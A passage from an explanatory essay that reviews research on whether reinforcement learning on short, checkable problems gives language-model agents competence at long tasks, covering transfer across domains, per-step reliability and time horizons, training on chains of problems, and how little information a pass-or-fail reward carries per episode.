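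A 3-billion-parameter Llama model given the same mathematics training gained an average of 1.41 points outside mathematics. Its score on a medical exam rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its score on easy programming problems fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. The opposite would be expected if gains carried over to tasks with similar reasoning patterns, though the medical gain may again come largely from a change in how the model gave its answers.

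### Why the results disagree

Huan and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both used GRPO on tens of thousands of mathematics problems, but Huan and colleagues found broad transfer while Hu and colleagues found almost none. Different starting models probably explain much of the gap. Huan and colleagues started with Qwen3-14B-Base, which had not been trained to answer questions, so it could learn from mathematics practice to reason at length and finish with a clear answer, which helps in almost any exam. Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded models with only pretraining. Their main model had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it had fewer general habits left to learn. It was also about a tenth the size of Qwen3-14B-Base.

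The two sets of results are much closer on medical exams, where a model needs facts it can't learn from mathematics. The score rose by 2.6 points on the exam Huan and colleagues used and fell by 2.8 on the one Hu and colleagues used.

Pretraining also makes these gains hard to interpret. Pretraining data already includes much mathematics, science and code, so when training on mathematics improves a science score, the model may simply be making better use of science it learned in pretraining. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning environments, reports that training on other subjects helps very little in areas that pretraining covers thinly, such as abstract logic. This agrees with the earlier experiment on artificial word problems, where reinforcement learning failed in a setting that pretraining had barely covered. Transfer to science or programming may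 therefore be stronger than transfer to work that people rarely write down, which probably includes much of the daily judgement in running a business.

Most of the tests also consist of questions with a single graded answer. A model could improve on every exam in the table without getting better at finding information and acting on it. It could also learn to act more carefully without scoring any higher.

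### When the model has to act

Amazon's *Portable Reasoning* tested a model on standard academic questions placed in web pages, where it had to read the question, click on a box and type its answer. The model did much worse on mathematics problems in this form than when it received them as plain text, and its accuracy on grade-school word problems collapsed. It often described the box and said it would type the answer, but did not work the answer out.

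The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems inside the web page, rewarding it only for submitting the correct answer. After about one pass through a few thousand questions, most of the gap between its performance in text and on the web page had closed. The model also improved at web-page versions of questions on history, law, medicine and other subjects, although it had trained only on mathematics.

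This suggests that the subject of the training may matter less than whether the model had to act and read the results. The model already had enough knowledge of mathematics but didn't use it when it had to operate a page. After it learned to do this in training on mathematics, it could also use its knowledge of history while operating a page.

A more modest explanation is that the model may have learned little more than to work out an answer before typing it, since the history questions appeared in the same kind of environment. Amazon suggests that earlier training for efficient clicking had suppressed the model's reasoning and that reinforcement learning brought it back, which would be another case of selecting an existing skill. Amazon gives no scores and describes no comparison with a model that practised the same problems as plain text, so the size and cause of the effect are both uncertain.

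Amazon also reports that first training agents on mathematics, code, charts and tables helped them with ordinary web tasks. An agent with this training handled pop-up windows and inspected the relevant part of a page before answering, while one trained directly on web tasks tended to stop too early. These are selected examples, but they are closer to an agent's real work than an exam in a web page is.

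Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a controlled test in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained copies of a 35-billion-weight model on the same 4,557 proof problems from mathematics textbooks. One copy saw only the problems. Another could consult the textbook as it worked, by viewing the table of contents, searching for keywords and reading sections. Three more copies received extracts from the book in advance and couldn't look anything else up.

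On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that requires repeated searches through a collection of documents, the original model scored 50.2%. The copy that had consulted textbooks during training scored 51.9%, and the copy that had seen only the problems scored 48.6%. The three copies that had received extracts also scored below the original. Training on the same problems therefore raised the score only when the model had to look things up during training.

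The differences are small, and the rewards also differed. The copy that consulted textbooks earned a bonus for correct proofs that used the book, and a second model judged whether each lookup was useful. When Kong and colleagues rewarded only correct proofs, the share of attempts that used the book fell from 36.9% to 6.7% even as the proofs improved, apparently because the model was learning to manage without it. So a model won't necessarily practise acting just because its environment allows it to, and an outcome reward can even discourage lookups if the model can succeed without them.

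Kong and colleagues also tested the copies on CL-bench, which measures how well a model learns from material in its prompt and involves no tools. The original scored 14.8%, the copy that had seen only the problems 16.2%, and the copy that had consulted textbooks 17.1%. But every trained copy got worse at the part of CL-bench that requires following a prescribed procedure. A proof can use any valid series of steps, so training on proofs does little to teach a model to follow a prescribed one. Agents often have to do this, for example when filing a tax return or processing a refund.

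Training a model to act in one environment doesn't necessarily help it in others either. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion weights, each in one of five environments: a web shop, a search tool, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. Training episodes were short, with at most 30 turns. Reinforcement learning raised scores in the training environment by 15 to 79 points. The average change across the other four environments ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Training the larger model in the grid world cut its web shop score from 28.6 to 10.3.

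Transfer within an environment was much stronger. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose by 60 points. The model seems to have learned how that shop worked, such as which actions were possible and what the pages looked like, and much of this was useless in a simulated kitchen. Amazon's model faced a smaller change, because it moved from mathematics to history but was still working in the web page.

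Training in several environments gave better results overall, and the choice of environment also matters. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents transferred better to unfamiliar environments when their training environments gave them more information to sort through and required more complex planning. In a direct test of the first factor, adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the agent saw consistently made it more robust in other domains. Tasks in such an environment can still be scored against an answer key, so checkable tasks can give a model practice at picking out what matters, even though the usual mathematics problem doesn't because it states everything the model needs.

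## How reliability at single steps adds up to longer tasks

The simplest argument that short training tasks are enough is that a small improvement in reliability at each step greatly increases how far an agent gets in a longer task.

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent has to get every step right, and its chance of getting each one right is s, regardless of what happened at the others. Its chance of completing the task is then sⁿ. Setting sⁿ equal to 0.5 and solving for n gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time:

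n = ln 0.5 / ln s

Suppose an agent's errors are independent and any error fails the task. If the agent gets 99% of steps right, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that length rises to about 693 steps. The second agent would score only 0.9 percentage points higher on a test of single steps, yet it can handle tasks ten times as long. When the share of steps it gets right, s, is close to 1, the length is roughly 0.69 / (1 − s), so halving the error rate doubles the length.

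*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that scores on short benchmarks can appear to level off while the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially. If this is right, RLVR on short problems will produce competence at long tasks as long as it keeps removing errors. But the formula assumes that steps fail independently, that a single error ruins the task, and that the agent already knows which steps to take.

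### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same idea to METR's time horizon data. Ord assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a human would need. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task lengthens by the 50% time horizon, which is the agent's half-life. An agent that completes a one-day task half the time would therefore complete a two-day task only 25% of the time.

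Under this hypothesis, an agent's 80% time horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Across six models, Ord's curve fit the data about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord compared the curves on a graph and ran no formal test.

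People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which gives the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ). The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and seems to fall as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found k was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate because of these results in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

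The shape of the curve matters most for work that has to be reliable. An agent with a 50% time horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of about nine minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only about 30 seconds if its failure rate fell over time as in a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of about 20.

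A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if agents didn't become more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for a hard one. If half of the tasks are easy, the agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. Its failure rate seems to drop from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second, although the rate is constant within each task. Nearly all the two-hour successes are on easy tasks.

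Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that, under a standard model of how tasks differ in difficulty, a curve with k below 1 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. METR's tasks seem to differ in difficulty in this way, since GPT-5 tended to either succeed on every attempt or fail on every attempt at a given task near its time horizon.

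Human time is also an uneven measure of the number of steps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, though difficulty rose with length outside that range. Time horizon data therefore can't show whether errors build up over a long task, which requires experiments that make the same task longer.

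### When the model already has the plan

In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Since the prompt supplied all the knowledge and the plan, the model only had to carry out the steps.

All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its errors were independent, its accuracy on each turn would have to be about 95% or lower, well below its first-turn accuracy. The models did become less accurate as they went on.

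To find out why models become less accurate as a task goes on, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers and measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With a perfect record, the models were still less accurate than on turn 1, which suggests that length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but earlier errors still made them less accurate. Pretraining may explain the effect of earlier errors, because it trains a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

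Reasoning models, the kind that began with o1, didn't become less accurate after earlier mistakes. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their previous answers were wrong as when all were right. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for correct answers instead of likely ones. A simpler explanation is that they ignored the earlier answers, because they worked out each turn afresh and the software deleted their previous reasoning. Sinha and colleagues found support for this explanation when deleting earlier turns also helped non-reasoning models.

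Reasoning models could also carry out many more steps within one turn. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add more than six numbers with 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, could add more than 100, and GPT-5 could add 2,176, which implies an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning mainly on short problems with checkable answers, so this is some of the best evidence that such training helps models carry out long tasks. But it's unclear how much of the gain came from the training, since ordinary models also managed more steps when they wrote out their reasoning.

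Reasoning models can still be less accurate on a step when it is part of a longer task. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao gave each model a short version of a task and a long version that began with the same steps but had twice as many in total. Accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the long version every time. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists that the model had to search. Extra material can therefore make a long task harder from the start, before the model has made any errors.

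### Training on chains of short problems

If long tasks require only reliable steps, training on single steps should improve performance on chains of them. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *h1* by joining grade-school word problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next problem. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet. They gave a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters the whole chain in one prompt and rewarded it only if its final answer was correct.

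The table shows the percentage of chains the model solved. The "if independent" column gives the model's starting accuracy on single problems raised to the power of the chain length.

| Problems in chain | Before training | Before training, if independent | After training on single problems | After training on chains of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 68.5 | 37.1 | 58.5 |
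| 3 | 20.1 | 56.7 | 21.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 47.0 | 6.7 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 38.9 | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

The model did far worse on chains of problems than its accuracy on single problems would predict. Training on single problems, with the same amount of compute as the chain training, made it better at single problems but barely changed its results on longer chains. Training on chains nearly tripled its score on chains of five, and it also solved a few chains of eight, which were longer than any it had trained on.

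Motwani and colleagues think that solving chains of problems requires skills that single problems don't, such as keeping track of intermediate results. In their model, the chance of getting step j right is p × σⱼ, where p is accuracy on a single problem and σⱼ is reliability at everything else the chain requires up to that step. The figures for chains of two imply that chain training raised σ₂ from about 0.51 to 0.79, while p rose only from 0.83 to 0.86. However, σ may partly reflect awkward numbers rather than these extra skills, because putting one problem's answer into the next can make the second problem itself harder.

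The order of training mattered too. The successful run started with single problems and worked up to chains of five. Training only on chains of five didn't help at that length, probably because the model solved so few of them that most groups of attempts gave it nothing to learn from. Training on chains of up to three raised the success rate on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, so the next stage had more successes to learn from. In the paper's simplified theory, the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially with chain length if the model trains only on full-length chains, but only linearly if it works up from short ones.

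Chain training also helped with some quite different tasks. Accuracy on propositional logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, whereas training on single problems lowered it to 12.4%. On a test of reading long documents, the score rose from 35.0% to 37.9%. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, a gain of one or two of the exam's 30 problems.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wanted a task that pretraining could not have covered. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by reversing it or removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights each function from worked examples, then trained copies of it with reinforcement learning, some on single functions and some on pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)). The tests used functions that hadn't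 appeared in the reinforcement learning.

The copy that practised single functions got about 90% of them right. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 81% of pairs and 73% of chains of three, but it solved fewer than 25% of pairs and almost no longer chains. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on chains of three, and from 1% to about 15% on chains of four. Another copy, trained without reinforcement learning on its own correct solutions to the same pairs, never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three. On the longer chains, the advantage of reinforcement learning on pairs grew when the models had more attempts, so by the pass@k test, the model seems to have learned a new skill.

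Yuan and colleagues also read the wrong answers on chains of three functions. More than half of the responses from the model trained on single functions ignored the chain altogether, for instance by applying one function and stopping. After training on pairs, this mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining errors were in applying individual functions. The initial training may partly explain the failure, since the model had first learned from about 116,000 examples that each involved a single function and may have learned to stop after one.

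The skill of combining functions carried over to Countdown, the number game described earlier. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown from examples solved 17% of problems with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on single string functions it solved about 20%, and after training that included pairs of functions it solved 35%. A model that had practised pairs of string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. An agent may therefore be able to learn to combine steps in one subject and apply that skill in another, if it can already do the individual steps there.

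Later experiments mostly support the view that practicing skills separately isn't enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed at problems that needed two skills together. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), He, Li and colleagues trained models to update data structures, such as lists and search trees. Training on single operations helped a little with long runs of insertions, and hardly at all when insertions and deletions alternated. Training on sequences of operations improved performance on those sequences and usually on single operations too.

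He and colleagues also prove a limit on how often a model can fail a task of T steps:

chance of failure ≤ C × ε

where ε is the error rate in single-step practice and C measures how poorly the practice covers the situations that arise during the whole task. C equals T if the practice matches those situations perfectly, and it is larger otherwise. With an error rate of 0.1% and a task of 100 steps, perfect coverage guarantees a failure rate of no more than 10%. If some situations are ten times rarer in practice than in the task, C is at least 1,000 and the guarantee disappears. An agent that has only ever written invoices from tidy records, for example, may be much less reliable once it has misfiled a payment.

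A small test with software tools showed the same pattern. Training on requests that needed one tool call didn't prepare a model for requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several prepared it for both. But these calls could run side by side, so the test provides little evidence about long tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

Researchers agree less about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems worked well if the model had first seen solved examples of two-part chains. Without those examples it didn't help, even though the model could already solve each part. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested chains of four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone never reached 3% accuracy. A model that started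 with examples of combined functions reached about 40% from the examples and about 50% after reinforcement learning, with half as much training.

*Select and Improve* describes its result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, but the length of the first chains may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues started with chains of two, which their model could sometimes solve. The experiments in *Select and Improve* started with chains of three or more, where the model may have had almost no successes to reinforce. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) made the structure harder in another way, by feeding the results of two string functions into a third, and found that reinforcement learning after supervised training still improved accuracy at a range of depths.

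These experiments count against the idea that practice at isolated steps is enough, but they don't show that a model needs training on long-run outcomes. The chains consisted of short problems, and a program could check each final answer at once. Practice at carrying results from one step to the next helped, and developers can easily create that practice from problems they already have.

### Repairing mistakes

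The formula sⁿ underestimates the chance of success if an agent can correct its errors. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of them, its effective error rate per step falls from 1 − s to (1 − s)(1 − r). An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten errors will therefore get as far as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. Training on mathematics seems to strengthen the habit of checking, so it could let an agent handle longer tasks even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

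Sinha and colleagues gave models no credit for repairing mistakes, and they note that self-correction could help in tasks where errors are easy to undo. But asking ordinary models to check their own answers only partly kept them from being influenced by earlier mistakes. Repair also depends on how soon an error is noticed and whether it can still be undone. A programmer whose change breaks a test finds out within minutes and can reverse it. A shopkeeper who sets prices too low may see sales rise and learn only from the year's accounts that every item sold at a loss. By then, the shopkeeper may have signed a lease on a second shop.

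### Choosing the steps

In the chain experiments, the prompt stated the steps or the operations to perform. Running a business also involves deciding what to do, and an agent can carry out a bad plan perfectly. If the agent chooses a workable plan with probability q and then has to complete n steps, its chance of success is

q × sⁿ

which can never be higher than q. An agent that chooses a workable strategy for the business 40% of the time will fail more often than it succeeds, even if it carries out every step perfectly. Better execution alone can't give it a 50% time horizon of any length on this kind of work.

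METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. Both results suggest that an agent's step accuracy on well-specified tasks can overstate how far it will get in a real job. Neither shows how much of the decline comes from the agent's choice of plan, since messy work is harder in other ways too.

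Someone who thinks short tasks are enough could reply that choosing a plan is just another step, and that training can raise q as well as s. That seems right for a proof or a program, where the model can try a plan and get a grade within minutes. Training a model to choose a business strategy is harder because the evidence about whether the choice was good comes only at the end.

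## How much a model can learn from one long training episode

A developer could train a model to choose good plans by having it carry out whole tasks and rewarding it for the outcomes. The usual objection is that the model would learn too little for the compute used, because it might generate a million tokens on a long task and then receive only a pass-or-fail reward. If that makes training on long tasks impractical, models will have to get long-run competence from short tasks or go without it.

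### Bits per episode

Information theory measures what a message can teach in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question is worth one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less if one of them was expected. If a model passes a task with probability p, the result of one attempt carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At a pass rate of 50%, that is exactly 1 bit. At 5%, it is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or 0.29 bits. A pass would be worth 4.32 bits, but it comes only once in twenty attempts, and each failure is worth just 0.074.

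If the episode is L tokens long, the reward supplies at most H(p) / L bits per token. That is 0.0001 bits for a 10,000-token episode at a 50% pass rate, and about 0.0000003 bits for a million-token episode at 5%. The table shows the inverse, the number of tokens the model has to generate for each bit.

| Pass rate | Bits per episode, at most | Tokens per bit, 10,000-token episodes | Tokens per bit, million-token episodes |
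|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 5% | 0.29 | 35,000 | 3.5 million |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 880,000 | 88 million |

Pretraining provides much more information per token than reinforcement learning, because the model finds out the right answer at every token. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model well into pretraining can mostly predict the next token, so Ord estimates the new information at about 3 bits in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). For reinforcement learning, Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable episode length for the first reasoning models and guessed a million for harder agent tasks, since METR had let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million per task, including the tokens it read. Ord concluded that the move to reinforcement learning had cut the information available per hour of training by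 a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Assuming 3 bits per token for pretraining, the ratio in the table is 30,000 for the shorter episodes at a 50% pass rate and about 10 million for the longer ones at 5%. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines, 2025) puts pretraining closer to 1 bit per token, which cuts each ratio to a third but hardly changes the argument.

They also derive the limit more formally for policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. Each attempt contributes a direction in which to change the weights, multiplied by the attempt's advantage. The direction depends on what the model wrote, but given the training so far, it adds no information about what the grader rewards. All of that information comes through the advantage, a single number. If the advantage can take B values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, regardless of episode length or model size.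 Partial credit therefore raises the limit slowly. A grader with 32 possible scores could supply at most 5 bits.

The limit of one bit per episode applies only to what the model learns about the reward. During a simulated year in business, an agent might read thousands of messages from suppliers and customers. Patel points out that an entrepreneur whose company fails has still learned a great deal, little of it from the fact that the company failed. Policy gradient training doesn't teach the agent to predict what its suppliers will do. Schulman and Thinking Machines note that other kinds of reinforcement learning could, so the limit applies to the methods now in use.

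### Why low pass rates make it worse

Patel adds that each attempt provides the least information when the model is weakest. In pretraining, a model learns most where it is most wrong, because seeing a token to which it had given probability p provides −log₂ p bits. If the model gave the right next word a 1 in 100,000 chance, seeing that word in pretraining provides 16.6 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model would have to guess the word, and being told whether the guess was right provides 0.00018 bits on average. Patel also thinks a model spends most of its training at such low pass rates, because raising the rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much computing power as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

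This is a serious problem for long tasks, because longer tasks usually have lower pass rates as well as longer episodes. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, uses 1,000 tokens per step and fails if it gets any step wrong. It completes a 14-step task about half the time, so it gets one bit for every 14,000 tokens. It completes a 140-step task about once in 1,300 attempts, so it gets one bit for every 16 million tokens, which is about 1,100 times as many tokens per bit.

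Developers can avoid much of this by lengthening tasks only as the model improves, as in the experiments with chains of short problems. Patel thinks self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, worked so well in games for a similar reason, since an opponent of equal strength keeps the pass rate near 50%.

Ord notes that a model also learns little from being told it succeeded when it already succeeds 99% of the time, yet many practical uses need it to be more reliable than that. This weakens the case for short tasks, because a model has to be extremely reliable at single steps before it can finish long tasks. If it gets 99.9% of steps right, at 1,000 tokens each, grading every step separately yields one bit per 88,000 tokens. Grading only the end of a 693-step task, which the model completes half the time, yields one bit per 693,000 tokens. The long task needs about eight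 times as many tokens per bit, a small difference compared with the factors of thousands or millions in the comparison with pretraining. It also gives practice in carrying results from one step to the next, which single-step tasks don't.

### Effective horizon length

An older version of the cost argument comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. The estimate used the formula

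training computation = F × H × K Pᵅ

where F is the computation the model performs per second of its experience, P is its number of parameters, and K and α are constants taken from earlier training runs. K Pᵅ is the number of data points the model needs. H, the effective horizon length, is how many seconds of experience make up one data point. Epoch AI describes it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. For a model that predicts words, one word may be enough. For a business strategy that pays off after a year, it may take the year.

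Cotra's example was a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. A person needs some hours of play, so Cotra set H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. With 3 billion parameters, 10¹¹ operations per second, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which Cotra priced at $200 million. If one second of play had been enough to tell a better learner from a worse one, the cost would have been roughly $60,000.

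H was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. The median estimate for transformative AI was 10³¹ operations if the horizon was around half a minute and 10³⁸, ten million times as many, if it was around a year. Cotra took the long horizons seriously because transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution produced that ability by selecting over whole generations. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later finding that Cotra underestimated how fast effective computing power would grow, so any given number of operations became feasible sooner than the forecast implied.

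Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested whether data requirements really grow in proportion to the horizon. They trained small networks to label handwritten digits, with a reward straight after each label. They then made the problem artificially long by setting the algorithm to credit each label with the rewards for later digits too, over horizons of up to 256 steps. Those later rewards had nothing to do with the label, so they acted as noise. The number of digits needed to reach 99% accuracy came close to

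a + b × h

where h is the horizon, and a and b depend on the size of the network and the target accuracy. Once b × h is much larger than a, doubling the horizon doubles the data, as Cotra assumed. For short horizons, a dominates and a longer horizon costs little extra. Hilton and colleagues could not say which case applies to realistic tasks. Their digits were also independent of one another, so the network never had to discover a sequence of actions that worked, which is often the hardest part of a long task. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites the result in support of matching the length of an agent's episodes to its competence.

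*Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), however, proves that for problems small enough to list every situation and action in a table, the number of episodes needed can grow only logarithmically with the horizon. Going from 10 steps to 1,000 would then take about three times as many episodes, though each would be 100 times as long. The method uses the same experience to evaluate every strategy in a large class, which is hardly practical for a language model. But the proof shows that a long horizon does not by itself require vastly more episodes.

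### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Ord's other argument relies on results from real training runs. Developers can improve a reasoning model's answers by training it more or by letting it write more tokens before it answers, which is known as inference scaling. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the two using charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. In the o1 chart, 100 times as many tokens raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. The o3 chart shows a roughly similar rate, with 10,000 times as much training raising accuracy from 26% to 88%.

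Labs could afford such increases because they initially spent very little on reinforcement learning. Ord suggests that the first reasoning models might have cost about 1% more to train than the models they were built from. By November 2025, Ord estimated, the amount of reinforcement learning had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. Ord also estimated that matching one of the jumps between early GPT models would take an increase of that size, and concluded that labs had nearly exhausted the cheap gains from more reinforcement learning.

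These estimates depend heavily on one mathematics exam and on slopes read from charts. They also concern a short task, so they are evidence that reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute in general, but only weak evidence about long episodes. Inference scaling may not fully replace reinforcement learning on long tasks. In a later comment, Ord guessed that the returns to inference scaling fall once a model has written about a million tokens, because it then fills its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and has to work from a shortened record.

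The low number of bits per episode can't explain the shallow slope by itself. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computing power per bit as pretraining, its curve would start further to the right but rise at the same rate. The slope becomes shallower only if the inefficiency gets worse as training goes on, which happens when episodes lengthen. The responses of DeepSeek's model grew longer at a fairly steady rate through much of its training. If length rises in proportion to the number of episodes, 100 times as much computing power allows only 10 times as many episodes, which would halve the slope. Running out of fresh problems could flatten the curve further, but developers can make more. So Ord's trend partly reflects how labs ran their early training, and it may not hold for later runs. Time horizons kept growing after Ord's forecast, although labs don't publish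 enough to show how much of this came from reinforcement learning.

### What a few bits can change

The bit counts are upper limits on information and, as Ord acknowledges, don't measure how useful that information is. Whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, but the information in pretraining data includes details that matter to almost nothing, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

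*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that calls itself speculative, builds a fuller reply on this point. In practice, reinforcement learning can produce large gains within ten updates, which pretraining almost never does. Reinforcement learning should be hopelessly slow if only the number of bits mattered. The post argues that pretraining pulls the model towards predicting every detail of a text, so the small part of the signal about success at a given task gets lost, whereas a reward for success is only about that success.

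As further evidence, the post notes that supervised training on a model's own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it provides a training target for every token. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model generated those tokens itself. Training on them adds little new information beyond which attempts succeeded, and reinforcement learning uses that information too.

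Pretraining is another part of the explanation. Older reinforcement learning systems had to learn everything from rewards. Hilton and colleagues estimated that a very large network trained from scratch would need about 18 million steps of a simple spaceship game to play as well as a person does after a few rounds. For the strategy game Dota 2, they estimated the gap between networks and people at a factor of 100 to 1,000. They expected smaller gaps for pretrained models, since a person new to a game already knows how to see and what a spaceship is. A pretrained language model already knows what a lease is and roughly why businesses fail, so reinforcement learning has to change only how it uses that knowledge.

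*LoRA Without Regret* provides experimental evidence that the change can be small. LoRA leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Schulman and Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt supplied one bit, the run supplied 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA added about 3 million weights, or 0.04% of the model, and reached the same accuracy as training all 8 billion. In a larger experiment with a Qwen model, small LoRA versions and full training improved almost identically, and both learned to backtrack and check their work. In supervised training on large datasets, however, the smaller LoRA versions reached their capacity and fell behind full training.

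This shows that a very small change to a model can produce the whole benefit of reinforcement learning on mathematics. It doesn't confirm the figure of one bit per episode, since 3 million weights can hold perhaps 6 million bits, far more than 320,000. The team also didn't test any long tasks.

A few bits can change a model's behavior a lot when they only have to select something the model has already learned. Choosing one of 1,000 equally likely habits takes about 10 bits. In October 2026, Surge AI reported a training run of 13,824 episodes, so pass/fail rewards could have supplied at most 13,824 bits. That is 1,728 bytes, enough for about 300 words of plain English. Instructions of that length could give a capable worker much the same habits that Mehta and colleagues saw in an agent trained at Surge AI, such as testing against the specification, but could not teach the worker tax law.

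Going by Ord's own figures, a small amount of reinforcement learning may teach a model to work productively for much longer than its training tasks lasted. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model it was probably built from and found that most of the improvement came from being able to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. If Ord is right, the reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the total cost.

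Even so, Ord suspects that learning from so few bits makes models narrow. Pretraining covers everything people write about, so a model that improved at one subject usually improved at thousands of others too. Reinforcement learning deepens the model's skill at whatever the lab chose to reward, and Ord expects fewer unplanned improvements elsewhere. DeepMind, for example, found that training a system on one Atari game usually made it worse at learning another.

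Few bits don't have to mean narrow learning, however. A general rule is often shorter than a list of special cases, so a model with little information to absorb may do better to learn the rule. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a version of this precise. It limits how much worse a model can do on new problems than on its training problems. Leaving out smaller terms, the limit is about

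√(0.35 C / m)

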